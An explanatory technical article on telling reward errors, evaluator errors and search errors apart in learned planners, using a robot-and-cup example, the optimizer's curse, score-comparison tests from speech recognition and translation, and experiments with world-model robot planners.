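# How to tell evaluator errors from reward errors in learned planners

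## Reward, evaluator and search in a planning system

A planner is a system that compares several possible courses of action before it acts. Examples include a chess program that looks a few moves ahead, a robot controller that predicts the results of several hundred arm movements and carries out the most promising one, and a language model that drafts many proofs and keeps those that a checking model scores highest. Engineers now train most planners instead of writing their rules by hand. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes to collect more of it.

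A learned planner may behave badly because the reward favoured the wrong thing, because the internal score it uses to compare plans misjudged what would earn reward, or because its search never found the better plan. These faults need different repairs, but the resulting behaviour often looks the same.

### The parts of a planner

Plaat (2026) gives the standard vocabulary in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games. The environment is in some state, such as a position in chess. The system takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In one of Plaat's exercises, a taxi on a small grid loses 1 point for each action, gains 20 for delivering its passenger and loses 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off.

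What counts in the end is the total. If the rewards along the way are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total reward is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. For board games γ is normally 1. A value function estimates this total before it has come in:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | the system is in state s]

The E stands for an average over chance and the policy's future actions. The value also follows a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. Learning algorithms use this to correct the estimate for one state against the estimate for the next without waiting for the game to finish.

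To compare plans, a planner also needs to know what its actions lead to. In chess, the rules determine this. A robot has no such rules for how a door swings or a block slides, so its designers train a world model, a learned predictor of the results of actions. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, studied planners that work from camera images. The world model predicts an encoded version of the scene after a candidate sequence of movements, and the planner scores the sequence by how far the predicted scene is from a picture of the goal. The smaller this distance, which they call the cost, the better the planner rates the plan.

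Search then determines which plans get scored. In a board game, the possible plans form a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each legal move. A position is worth as much as its best successor on the planner's turn and its worst successor on the opponent's. In principle, a program could work back from finished games to the root, but chess has roughly 10⁴⁷ positions, so the program cuts the tree off at some depth and applies an evaluation function to the positions there. Plaat describes the search as exact but slow and the evaluation as fast but approximate. The search is still needed because a static evaluation of a position misses a capture two moves later.

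Robot movements are continuous, so they don't form a neat search tree. Jia and colleagues' planners instead use the cross-entropy method, a kind of guided sampling. In one set-up, the planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 10 with the lowest cost, draws new sequences around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. It scores 9,000 candidates for one plan, which is a small fraction of the sequences the arm could carry out.

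### Three scores and three errors

Any plan has three scores that are easily confused. The intended goal, U, scores how well the plan's real outcome matches what the designers want. The training reward, R, is the external signal that the system learned to increase, and a plan's R is the total reward it actually earns. The evaluator, V, is whatever scores plans or positions while the planner is choosing, including any predicted outcomes that the score depends on. V is named after the value function, the most familiar kind of evaluator, but a handwritten chess heuristic or the distance to a goal image can also be an evaluator. The planner carries out the plan with the highest V among those its search has considered.

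A reward error occurs when R ranks an outcome equal to or above one that is better by the standard of U. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that training language models on mathematics usually rewards a correct final answer, which a model can reach through faulty logic or lucky mistakes. Such a solution gets the same reward as a sound one, so the reward does not favor the sound one in training.

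An evaluator error is a case where V ranks plans differently from the reward they would really earn. The yardstick here is R and not U. An evaluator that accurately predicts a badly chosen reward is a correct evaluator, and the blame for what follows belongs to the reward. (Alignment researchers dispute a related division, between outer and inner alignment.)

A correct evaluator also does not have to equal the reward. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, describe reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run. When the taxi has its passenger aboard and is four moves and a drop-off away from the end of the trip, the rest of the trip earns 20 − 5 = 15 without discounting, while the next move earns −1. An evaluator that returned −1 here would match the immediate reward but be useless for planning, because every ordinary move earns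 −1, including moves in the wrong direction.

Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so an evaluator may also add the same error to every candidate's score without changing any decision, as Jia and colleagues note. When outcomes depend partly on chance, V has to predict the average R, so a sensible plan that fails through bad luck is not evidence of an error in any part of the system.

A search error occurs when V scores a better plan above the chosen one, but the search never considered that plan. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. It replaced a robot planner's learned world model with the simulator's true dynamics, so that the planner's predictions could not be wrong, and left the search budget (the amount of searching) and the cost unchanged. Success barely rose, and on one task it fell. The paper traced the remaining failures to the search. It notes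 that this finding covers only that budget and that cost, and that a larger search might have done better.

One system can suffer from all three errors at once, so finding one does not clear the others.

### A robot and a cup

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a building. A fast route takes 3 minutes, but the cup breaks. A slow route takes 6 minutes, and the cup arrives intact. The designers want an intact cup, so U is higher for the slow route.

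Reward 1 gives 10 points for delivery and subtracts 1 per minute. It gives the same 10 points whether the cup arrives whole or in pieces, so the fast route earns 10 − 3 = 7 and the slow route earns 10 − 6 = 4. This is a reward error because even a planner with a perfect evaluator and an exhaustive search will take the fast route.

Reward 2 is the same but subtracts a further 20 if the cup breaks. The fast route now earns −13 and the slow one still earns 4, which is the order the designers wanted. But suppose the evaluator estimates a 10% risk of breakage on the fast route, when the cup is certain to break. This evaluator error gives the fast route a score of 10 − 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 5, compared with 4 for the slow route, so the robot takes the fast route again.

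| | Fast route (3 minutes, cup breaks) | Slow route (6 minutes, cup intact) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Reward 2 | −13 | 4 |
| Evaluator under reward 2, risk put at 10% | 5 | 4 |

An estimate above 10% can cause the same error. With an estimated risk of q, the fast route scores 7 − 20q, which stays above 4 until q reaches 15%.

In both cases an onlooker sees a robot hurry down a corridor and arrive with a broken cup. A search error would look the same. The evaluator could score the two routes correctly at −13 and 4, and the cup would still break if the route-finder had proposed only the fast one. A successful repair can also mislead the designer. Under reward 2, a designer who raised the penalty for breakage above 30 would see the robot switch to the slow route and might conclude that the reward had been at fault, even though the evaluator would still put the risk at 10%.

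### Wrong predictions and wrong scoring

The evaluator in the example predicted the wrong outcome. It could also have arrived at 5 by correctly predicting that the cup would break but subtracting 2 points for the breakage instead of 20. Evaluator errors are therefore either wrong predictions or wrong scores for correct predictions. More data about corridors and cups would help only with the first kind.

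Scoring real outcomes with the same rule the planner applies to predicted ones separates errors in the rule from errors in the predictions. Jia and colleagues did this on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Their type of planner works towards a goal image without any reward, so task success takes the place of R. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked success gets a better score than a randomly picked failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The planner's scoring rule, a cost, had an AUROC of 0.94 on real outcomes but 0.54 on the world model's predictions of those outcomes, so the fault was in the predictions rather than the rule. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen movement would open a door, but in the simulator the door stayed half open.

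Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found the reverse in a simulated world of two rooms. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Among three versions of the world model, better one-step prediction went with better planning only for near goals; for far goals, the least accurate version did best. Singh concluded that the problem was the planner's objective and that the model needed no additions. Jia and colleagues report that a better objective fixed most of the long-distance failures.

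A scoring rule can also fail simply because the planner cannot reach the goal within the steps it looks ahead. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the world model with the real simulator on sixteen Metaworld tasks to separate the effect of prediction errors from the effect of where the target lies. They found that the model's predictions were a useful guide only for targets near the end of its imagined sequence of states. Jia and colleagues encountered the same problem under Metaworld's official protocol, which sets the goal 100 steps ahead of a planner that looks 6 steps ahead. No candidate reaches the goal, so the remaining distance is a poor guide to which one has made a useful start. Prediction error is not the cause, since the problem would remain even if the model predicted all 6 steps perfectly.

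### Why the winning plan tends to be overrated

Every real evaluator makes some errors, so a plan's score is its true worth plus an error. Even if the errors average zero over all the candidates, the winner's error is positive on average, because a plan reaches the top partly by being good and partly by having an error in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased.

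The size of the effect is easy to work out in the simplest case, where all the plans are equally good and the errors are independent draws from one normal distribution. The winner's overrating is then just the expected maximum of n draws. For three plans it is 0.85 standard deviations. For 10, 100 and 1,000 plans it is about 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2. A formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, reproduces these figures:

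expected maximum ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

If the robot's evaluator made errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-looking of 100 equally good routes would seem about 5 points better than it was. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of routes, and each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

Real differences between plans shrink the effect. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values lie a set distance apart. At a gap of one standard deviation the winner's overrating falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. At a gap of three it falls to 0.07, and the best option wins 98% of the time. (The original paper had 0.22 for the one-deviation gap, because of a mistake in the simulation. The curse fades more slowly than they first reported.)

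*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a more general expression for language-model systems that propose changes to themselves and keep whichever scores best. Let σ be the spread of the measured scores, h² the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ the expected maximum from the simple case. The winner is overrated by (1 − h²)σκ, and its real advantage over the average candidate is h²σκ. With 100 candidates and h² at one half, each comes to about 1.25σ, so the winner's real advantage is half of what it appears to be. As long as the errors are independent and identically distributed, the curse is a reason to distrust the winning score but not to choose another plan.

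Errors in a learned evaluator are seldom uniform, though. A world model predicts well near its training data and badly away from it, so a search for high scores will drift towards regions where the errors are large. In those regions, the plan with the best score is usually the one the model overrates most. Jia and colleagues examined the lowest-cost candidate in each of 112 Metaworld tasks with one of their world models. It failed in 68 tasks, and in all 68 the real cost was higher than the predicted cost, by a median factor of 2.3.

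The overrating can also exceed 3.2 standard deviations. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and well calibrated, fitted to data from randomly assigned treatments, yet the treatment it recommends achieves nothing. All of the predicted benefit comes from an estimation error in a region where data are sparse, and the construction allows the overrating to be arbitrarily large. The example is stylised, but plain linear regression with many variables behaves in a similar way. For planners, this means that good average accuracy on past data is weak evidence that a model is accurate about the one plan an optimizer picks.

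The curse can affect an evaluator before planning starts. Q-learning, a standard training method, updates the value of an action using the highest estimated value among the actions that could follow it. Murphy (2024) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field. From the starting state, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also earns 0, but leads to a state with many possible actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Going left is worse on average, but the highest of so many noisy estimates will probably be positive, so the algorithm may learn to go left. The same effect occurs in best-of-n selection, where a system samples n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

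### Models that can fill either role

A reward model learns to predict human or other judgments, and its predictions then serve as a reward. A verifier is a model or test that scores a language model's partial or finished answers. In practice, either can be used in training or planning, although the names suggest that reward models belong to training and verifiers to planning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers models that score reasoning step by step and sorts their uses into two groups: ranking and searching among candidate answers at run time, and supplying rewards for reinforcement learning. The system Math-Shepherd appears in both groups.

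A score should therefore be classified by how it is used, whatever it is called. If training adjusted the weights to increase the score, it belongs to R. If the system uses the score to choose an action or answer at run time, it belongs to V. A score used in both ways belongs to both, and each use needs its own check.

In *RoVer* (2025), a robot policy with frozen weights proposes an action, the system generates variations on it, and a "process reward model" scores them all. The robot carries out the action with the top score. Since the policy doesn't change, the reward model is an evaluator for that policy, despite its name, and its misjudgments are evaluator errors. If a check on final answers operates only during training, however, the finished model is tested without it, and the check's blind spots are reward errors.

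In actor-critic methods, one network (the critic) learns to estimate future reward, and its estimates guide updates to the weights of another network, which chooses actions. The critic therefore affects training, but it is still only a predictor of R. When its estimates are wrong, the error is in its prediction of the reward, and the reward itself may be fine.

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses verification both as a reward during training and as an evaluator during search. Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier to grade proofs at 1, 0.5 or 0, then trained a proof generator with those grades as the main part of its reward. For the hardest problems, they also used verification scores at run time, when a single model both writes and grades the proofs. The system starts with 64 proofs, produces 64 separate analyses of each, and keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores for another round of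 refinement. It stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 checks.

Suppose such a grader regularly misses one kind of gap in an argument. Training will have rewarded proofs with that gap, and the run-time search will keep selecting them. V and R agree, so by definition there is no evaluator error. The flaw is a reward error, and comparing the two scores will not expose it. Finding it requires an outside judgment, which Shao and colleagues got by having mathematicians grade the highest-scoring proofs.

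## Comparing how a better plan and the chosen plan were scored

A broken cup looks the same whichever part of the robot failed, but the scores behind the failure differ and are easy to check. The tester needs one failure and one reference plan, meaning a plan the tester knows is better than the one the planner chose. For the robot, the fast route is the chosen plan and the slow route is the reference. The tester then checks whether the training reward R and the evaluator V each score the reference higher than the chosen plan.

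A score "prefers" the reference only if it is strictly higher for the reference than for the chosen plan. A tie counts as a no, because it gives the planner no basis for choosing the better plan.

| Does R prefer the reference? | Does V prefer the reference? | Cause of the failure | Cup example (slow route against fast route) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Search error | R: 4 against −13. V: 4 against −13. The route-finder proposed only the fast route. |
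| Yes | No | Evaluator error | R: 4 against −13. V: 4 against 5. |
| No | No | Reward error | R: 4 against 7. V: 4 against 7. |
| No | Yes | The search missed the reference, and V departs from R in a helpful direction | R: 4 against 7. V: 4 against 2. The route-finder proposed only the fast route. |

When R and V both score the slow route higher than the chosen one, the robot would have taken it if the search had produced it, so the search records should show that the route is missing. If the records include it, the fault lies in the step that turns scores into an action. For example, some robot planners execute the average of their best candidates instead of the single best one, and the average can fail even when the best candidate works.

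If neither the evaluator nor the reward scores the slow route higher, the reward is at fault, but the evaluator may be wrong too. If the designers replaced reward 1 with reward 2, the retrained evaluator could still underestimate the risk of breakage, which is the evaluator error in the table. The tester therefore has to repeat the test after each repair.

If only V ranks the slow route higher, the reward is wrong even though V's ranking matches the designers' preference. Suppose reward 1, which ignores breakage, is in use and the evaluator wrongly predicts a crowd in the fast corridor. It estimates a trip of 8 minutes and a score of 10 − 8 = 2, below the slow route's 4. If the designers repair only the search, the robot will start delivering intact cups. But any further training that includes trips down the fast corridor will correct the estimate to 3 minutes and raise the score to 7, and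 the robot will go back to breaking cups.

Comparing V takes two calls to the evaluator, with the weights and look-ahead the planner had when it chose. Comparing R takes more effort, because the tester has to run both plans or find their rewards in old logs. If chance affects the outcome, one run of each plan is not enough.

### Ng's test for speech recognizers and helicopters

Engineers have long used a version of this test with a single score, which *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) calls the optimization verification test. The book's first example is a speech recognizer that scores a candidate sentence by the estimated probability that it is the correct transcript of a recording. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000ᴺ possible sentences of N words, far too many to score, so the recognizer uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best candidates as it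 goes.

Suppose someone says "I love machine learning" and the system outputs "I love robots". The engineer scores both sentences. If the correct one has the higher score, the search missed it, and keeping more candidates may help. If its score is equal or lower, the scoring function is at fault, and a better search would find the wrong sentence more reliably.

Ng recommends repeating the comparison for every error in a development set, the examples engineers set aside for tuning, because a single error is a poor guide to where to focus effort. If 95% of the errors come from the scoring function and 5% from the search, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the errors.

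Ng's other example is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. The reward might be −1,000 for a crash and some positive number for a safe landing, depending on how smooth it was. The learned landings are worse than a human pilot's, so the engineer compares the rewards of the pilot's trajectory and the learned one. If the pilot's is higher, the learning algorithm has failed to maximize a sensible reward. If it isn't, the reward needs to be improved. The pilot's landing only has to be better than the system's, not the best possible.

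The speech example checks only V and the helicopter example checks only R, so neither can distinguish between two possible causes. A recognizer's scoring function may be wrong because it predicts the training signal poorly or because the signal itself is flawed. A helicopter that fails to maximize a sensible reward may have a poor evaluator or a poor search. Checking both V and R on the same pair of plans separates these causes.

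Wrong predictions need a separate check. Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give the example of a helicopter controller that learns in a simulator. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the simulator is the problem. The engineer compares the controller's cost-function value with the human pilot's only if the controller also flies badly in simulation.

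Researchers still use this comparison in speech recognition. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) counted a search error whenever the model gave the true transcript a higher probability than the system's output. This happened in at most 1% of cases, and model errors were far more common. The paper adds that the count is incomplete, because the search may have missed a third sentence with a higher probability than both, and the highest probability the model would give any sentence is unknown.

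### When the best-scoring translation is empty

For machine translation, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a way to compute that highest probability. A translation model builds a sentence word by word and scores it by summing the logarithms of the words' probabilities. Each logarithm is negative, so each added word lowers the score. If the best complete translation so far scores −12, no continuation of a partial translation at −13 can score higher, and the program can discard that partial translation. The method starts from the score that beam search found and searches all the translations that could still beat it. It is too slow for everyday translation, but it guarantees the best-scoring output.

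They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. BLEU, in the table below, measures how much the output overlaps with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the model's top-scoring translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (best next word only) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
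| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model scored an empty translation highest. Ordinary beam search produced decent German only because it failed to find the highest-scoring translation. Keeping 100 candidates instead of 10 made little difference, and the search still missed the highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences.

Stahlberg and Byrne count a search error whenever the search misses the translation that V scores highest, even if that translation is bad. If a search error is instead defined as a better plan that the search never considered, missing an empty translation doesn't count, because it does no harm. Those sentences contain an evaluator error, since V scores the empty translation above the human one, and the weak search happens to hide it. A tester who looked only at bad outputs from beam search could miss this error altogether.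 The comparison identifies the cause of failures that have occurred, but an evaluator may have other errors that the present search has not yet exposed.

The fault was a general bias towards short output. When Stahlberg and Byrne banned translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the best-scoring ones were between 0.3 and 0.5 times its length. Forcing exact search to match the length of the human translation helped. On the 48% of sentences where this slower search finished, it scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search. Other network designs had the same problem, with empty translations ranging from 25.8% in a larger, highly tuned model to 47.7% in an older recurrent one.

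Later language models can also give an empty answer the highest score. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) applied the same exact-search method to models of up to 7 billion parameters, including some tuned to follow instructions. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that the top-scoring answer of the instruction-tuned models was sometimes empty, more often when the request was open-ended. Non-empty top-scoring answers were usually good.

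### Known solutions in robot planning

Jia and colleagues applied the comparison to their camera-guided planners. In PushT, one of their four simulated environments, a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a target position. For each task, they replayed the actions from 30 steps of a recorded demonstration in the simulator and used the final image as the goal. The replayed actions are a known solution, so they serve as the task's reference plan.

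They scored the known solution with the planner's own cost, where lower is better, and compared it with every candidate plan the optimizer had evaluated. If the known solution had a lower cost than all of them, they labelled the failure a search failure. Otherwise, at least one failing candidate had scored at least as well as the known solution, and they labelled the failure a scoring failure, their name for an evaluator error. Ng's test compares the known solution only with the planner's final output. On the official PushT episodes, both versions classified every failure the same way.

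These planners have no training reward, so the cost of the real outcome stands in for R. The known solution reaches the goal picture, so its real cost is 0 and no other plan can have a lower one. Every failure therefore falls in the top two rows of the four-outcome table, and the study could not have detected a badly chosen goal.

| Environment | World model | Failures | Search errors among them |
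|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall (reach a goal through a door) | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (robot-arm tasks) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (a simulated kitchen) | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

In most failures on PushT and Wall, the planner missed a plan that scored better under its own cost than the one it chose. On Metaworld and RoboCasa, every failure came from the evaluator. The RoboCasa evidence is the weakest, because a robot that did not move solved 69 of the 90 tasks.

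To check the verdicts, the researchers returned to 64 PushT tasks and executed 900 recorded candidates per task for each of two versions of the planner. The standard version had failed on 20 tasks. In 17 of them, none of the candidates worked, so choosing a different one would not have helped, and the known solution had a lower cost than all 900. In the other 3, at least one candidate worked, but the planner chose a failing one that had a lower cost. Executing the candidates and comparing costs led to the same verdict on all 28 failures across the two versions.

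On Metaworld, the AUROC figures given earlier (0.94 on real outcomes, 0.54 on predictions) show that the evaluator errors came from the world model's predictions. The gap was wider within a single task, where the cost ranked the successful plan above the failed one in 98% of pairs on real outcomes but only 25% on predictions. The 25% is worse than chance because the optimizer had picked its plans for their low predicted cost, an instance of the optimizer's curse.

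A short calculation shows how large the errors must be. Write the predicted cost of a plan as its real cost plus an error ε. The known solution's real cost is 0, and suppose every failed candidate's real cost is at least Δ. A failed candidate can look as cheap as the known solution only if

ε(known solution) − ε(candidate) ≥ Δ

so the errors on the two plans have to differ by at least the real gap between them. On Metaworld they did. The median predicted cost was 0.58 for the known solution and 0.32 for the optimizer's cheapest candidate, while their real costs were 0 and 0.63.

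Small errors make a search verdict likely. If σ is the scale of the errors and the planner tries n candidates, the known solution comes out cheapest with probability at least 1 − δ once

Δ ≥ σ√(8 ln(2(n + 1)/δ))

For 9,000 candidates and a probability of 95%, the gap has to be about 10σ. The bound assumes that the errors average zero, have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and are independent of the real costs. It also assumes that the candidates are fixed in advance, which is not true of the cross-entropy method. The bound is a guide to what to expect from these planners, not a guarantee.

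### Testing the verdicts with repairs

If the verdicts are right, more search should help on PushT and do little on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues raised the number of candidates per round from 300 to 1,200. Before measuring any real costs, they predicted that the rank correlation between improvements in predicted cost and improvements in real cost would be above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld. For the two world models, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.24 on PushT, and −0.10 and −0.02 on Metaworld.

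On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but with DINO-WM the median real cost rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67, and the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43. On PushT, the number solved with DINO-WM rose from 62 to 70 of 96. With JEPA-WM, the number solved rose in both environments, from 68 to 70 on PushT and from 27 to 34 on Metaworld, though chance could explain the Metaworld gain. The difference between the environments is statistically clear only for DINO-WM.

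Searching less did not help on Metaworld either. With 30 candidates per round instead of 300, the DINO-WM planner solved 9 of 28 development tasks instead of 13, and every failure was still an evaluator error. Even 450 candidates in total were enough to find a bad plan that the model scored as better than the known solution.

The researchers also tried repairs that used recorded demonstrations. For each task, they retrieved demonstration segments in which the robot's own start and end positions roughly matched the ones it needed. One repair added these segments to the planner's final candidates and selected the candidate with the lowest cost. On PushT, this raised success from 62 to 78 of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM. All 30 repaired failures were search errors, and none of the 10 evaluator errors was repaired. On Metaworld, a demonstration had the lowest cost in only one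 of 112 tasks with DINO-WM and in none with JEPA-WM, so the evaluator scored good candidates worse than the ones selected.

Two other repairs use demonstrations. A warm start places them in the first round of the search and lets the search refine them. Averaging carries out the mean of the 30 nearest demonstrations without using the world model. The warm start should do better than averaging only where the evaluator is sound. On PushT, the warm start solved 80 and 79 of 96 tasks with the two models, and averaging solved 44. On Wall, the warm start solved 59 of 64 tasks and averaging solved 3, because the demonstrations pass through the door at different moments and their average misses it. Averaging did better on 168 new Metaworld tasks, solving 127 compared with 100 and 102 for the warm start, and on RoboCasa, where it solved 88 of 90 and the warm start solved 77.

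The Metaworld tasks also allowed the evaluator to be tested without the search, by choosing among the 30 nearest demonstrations. At least one of these worked in 159 of the 168 tasks. Choosing by the cost of the real outcome found a working demonstration in 134 or 135 tasks. Choosing by the predicted cost found one in only 84 or 87, fewer than the 93 found by always taking the nearest demonstration.

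However, averaging relied on a retrieval step that uses the robot hand's target position, which a planner might not have. Without that position, averaging solved 13 of the 168 tasks instead of 127. Much of its lead over the warm start came from placing the hand correctly on tasks where both methods had placed the object. When only the object's placement counted, that lead could have been due to chance, but averaging still clearly beat the evaluator's choice among the same demonstrations.

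On RoboCasa, Jia and colleagues tried to repair the evaluator. Further training of the world models on kitchen demonstrations raised the number of tasks solved from 75 to 82 out of 90 with DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 with V-JEPA-2-AC. A new scoring rule ranked a prepared set of plans much better than the old rule did, but planning with it solved 74 tasks with DINO-WM and 80 with V-JEPA-2-AC, no more than before. When the search optimized the new rule, it found new plans that the rule scored too highly.

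The four environments differ in more than the accuracy of their models, so the verdicts might reflect those other differences rather than the evaluator. To rule this out, the researchers kept PushT, its tasks and its planner the same and damaged only the world model, by quantizing its predictor (rounding the weights to use fewer bits each). The shares of evaluator errors below come from about 32 development tasks per setting, and the successes come from 96 new episodes.

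| Precision of the predictor | Evaluator errors among failures: DINO-WM | Evaluator errors among failures: JEPA-WM | Warm-start successes: DINO-WM | Warm-start successes: JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 33% | 86 | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 0% | 57 | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 38% | 44 | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 73% | 6 | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Averaging doesn't use the model, so it solved 53 episodes at every precision. As the model got worse, evaluator errors replaced search errors, and the better repair eventually switched from the warm start to averaging. (The 0% for JEPA-WM at 6 bits is based on three failures.) These shifts are the best evidence in the study that the test responds to the evaluator, because nothing else changed. The exact precision at which the better repair switched is uncertain, because the two repairs were statistically close on either side of it.

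Verdicts on single failures were a weaker guide to which repair would work. Of 446 failures on the new episodes, 188 were fixed by exactly one of the two repairs. The verdict matched the successful repair in 151 of those 188, compared with about 136 expected from shuffled verdicts. The improvement over shuffled verdicts was clear for DINO-WM but could be chance for JEPA-WM.

A rule that used the verdicts to choose one repair for each model and precision solved 678 of the 960 new episodes, compared with 530 for always averaging and 517 for always using the warm start. But Jia and colleagues report that comparing the plain planner's success rate with that of averaging, or just trying both repairs, would have led to the same choice in every setting they ran. They conclude that the diagnosis explains such decisions but does not improve them. Both repairs were easy to try here, and success rates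 can rank only the repairs that someone has tried. Comparing scores may be more useful when the candidate repair is a new world model or a much larger search.

### How far a verdict reaches

Each verdict is based on one reference plan, and a different reference could change it. For example, an evaluator may score one good translation badly and another well. Jia and colleagues checked this by using other successful plans as references. The verdict stayed the same for all 20 PushT failures they re-examined, for 49 of 50 on Metaworld and for 170 of 187 with the quantized models. This suggests that the choice of reference matters little for short robot tasks, where successful plans tend to resemble each other, but it may matter more for proofs or essays.

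How a failure is classified also depends on which candidates the planner recorded. For the 64 PushT development tasks, the researchers had 900 of the 9,000 candidates, and for Wall they had only those from the final round. A discarded candidate might have scored better than the known solution, in which case a failure classified as a search error was actually an evaluator error.

With a learned world model, checking whether any candidate plan would have worked is not enough to tell whether the search or the evaluator was at fault. The cross-entropy method samples around whatever scores well, so an evaluator that scores good plans poorly will also steer the search away from them, and none may be left by the last round. Scoring a known solution separates the two cases. *IMWM* checked only the candidates, but its planner used the true dynamics. In 127 of 139 failed episodes on a cube-moving task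 and 86 of 87 on a two-room navigation task, no candidate reached the goal at either of the two moments when the planner recorded its options. When some candidates did reach it, the cost almost always ranked one of them first, so the paper had good grounds to attribute the failures to the search.

The reference plan has to fit within the planner's look-ahead. Under Metaworld's official protocol, which sets distant goals, the demonstration's opening moves did not score better than the planner's candidates in any of 44 failures. We can learn little about the predictions from these comparisons, because distant goals would still be a problem even if the predictions were perfect. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, a planner that used the real simulator and looked five steps ahead succeeded 92% of the time when the goal was five steps away, but only 41% when it was twenty steps away.

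Distant goals can also expose a bad scoring rule that would go unnoticed on short tasks. In the two-room world of *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, the planner's cost rose with distance from the goal only up to about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so a planner could lower its cost by moving away. Of 37 failures on distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began. The world model's predictions were still good at three times the planner's look-ahead. With the same world model and search, replacing the cost with a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining raised success from 26% to 98%. Jia and colleagues' short tasks could not have revealed a fault like this, because their known solutions end exactly at the goal, where the cost is 0.

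A search verdict means that the planner would have selected the reference if the search had generated it. A larger search may still fail, because finding a similar plan may take far more candidates, or better ones. An evaluator verdict does not rule out that the search also missed other good plans that V would have scored above the chosen one.

The most serious limitation of this test is that it requires a better plan. Demonstrations, human experts and scripted solutions can supply one for tasks that people already know how to do, but there may be no such source for a planner that outperforms its designers. A longer run of the same planner is a biased substitute because it picks its plan for having a high V. V will therefore nearly always score that plan above the original choice, and the test will attribute the error to the search even when the evaluator is poor. For a fair comparison, the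 better plan has to come from a source that did not use V to find it.

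## Changing the amount of search

Comparing how two plans were scored requires already knowing which one is better. A test that doesn't require this is to let the planner search more and plot three scores for the plans it chooses: the evaluator's score V, the reward R that the plans actually earn, and U, how well they meet the designers' goal.

To test a planner that picks the best of 10 candidate plans, the tester reruns it on the same tasks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, changing nothing else. At each search size, the tester records V for every chosen plan, carries out the plan to measure R, and gets a judgment of U from people or from a check that was not used in training. Averaging each score over the tasks gives three curves plotted against the number of candidates.

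V will nearly always rise as search increases, because a search that includes all the candidates of a smaller one cannot end with a lower best score. A rising V is therefore no evidence that the planner is improving. The diagnosis depends on whether R and U also rise.

The cup-carrying robot can produce each of the main patterns. In the table below, a small search finds only one of the two routes, and a larger search finds both.

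| Reward and evaluator | Route chosen (small → larger search) | V | R | Cup | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 2, risk of breakage put at 10% | slow → fast | 4 → 5 | 4 → −13 | intact → broken | Evaluator error |
| Reward 1, correct evaluator | slow → fast | 4 → 7 | 4 → 7 | intact → broken | Reward error |
| Reward 2, correct evaluator | fast → slow | −13 → 4 | −13 → 4 | broken → intact | Search error |

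A little algebra shows how R can fall while V rises. Write V as R plus an error ε. Then

change in R = change in V − change in ε

When the evaluator underestimates the risk, its error is 0 on the slow route and 5 − (−13) = 18 on the fast one, so R changes by 1 − 18 = −17. R falls whenever the error on the chosen plan increases by more than V does.

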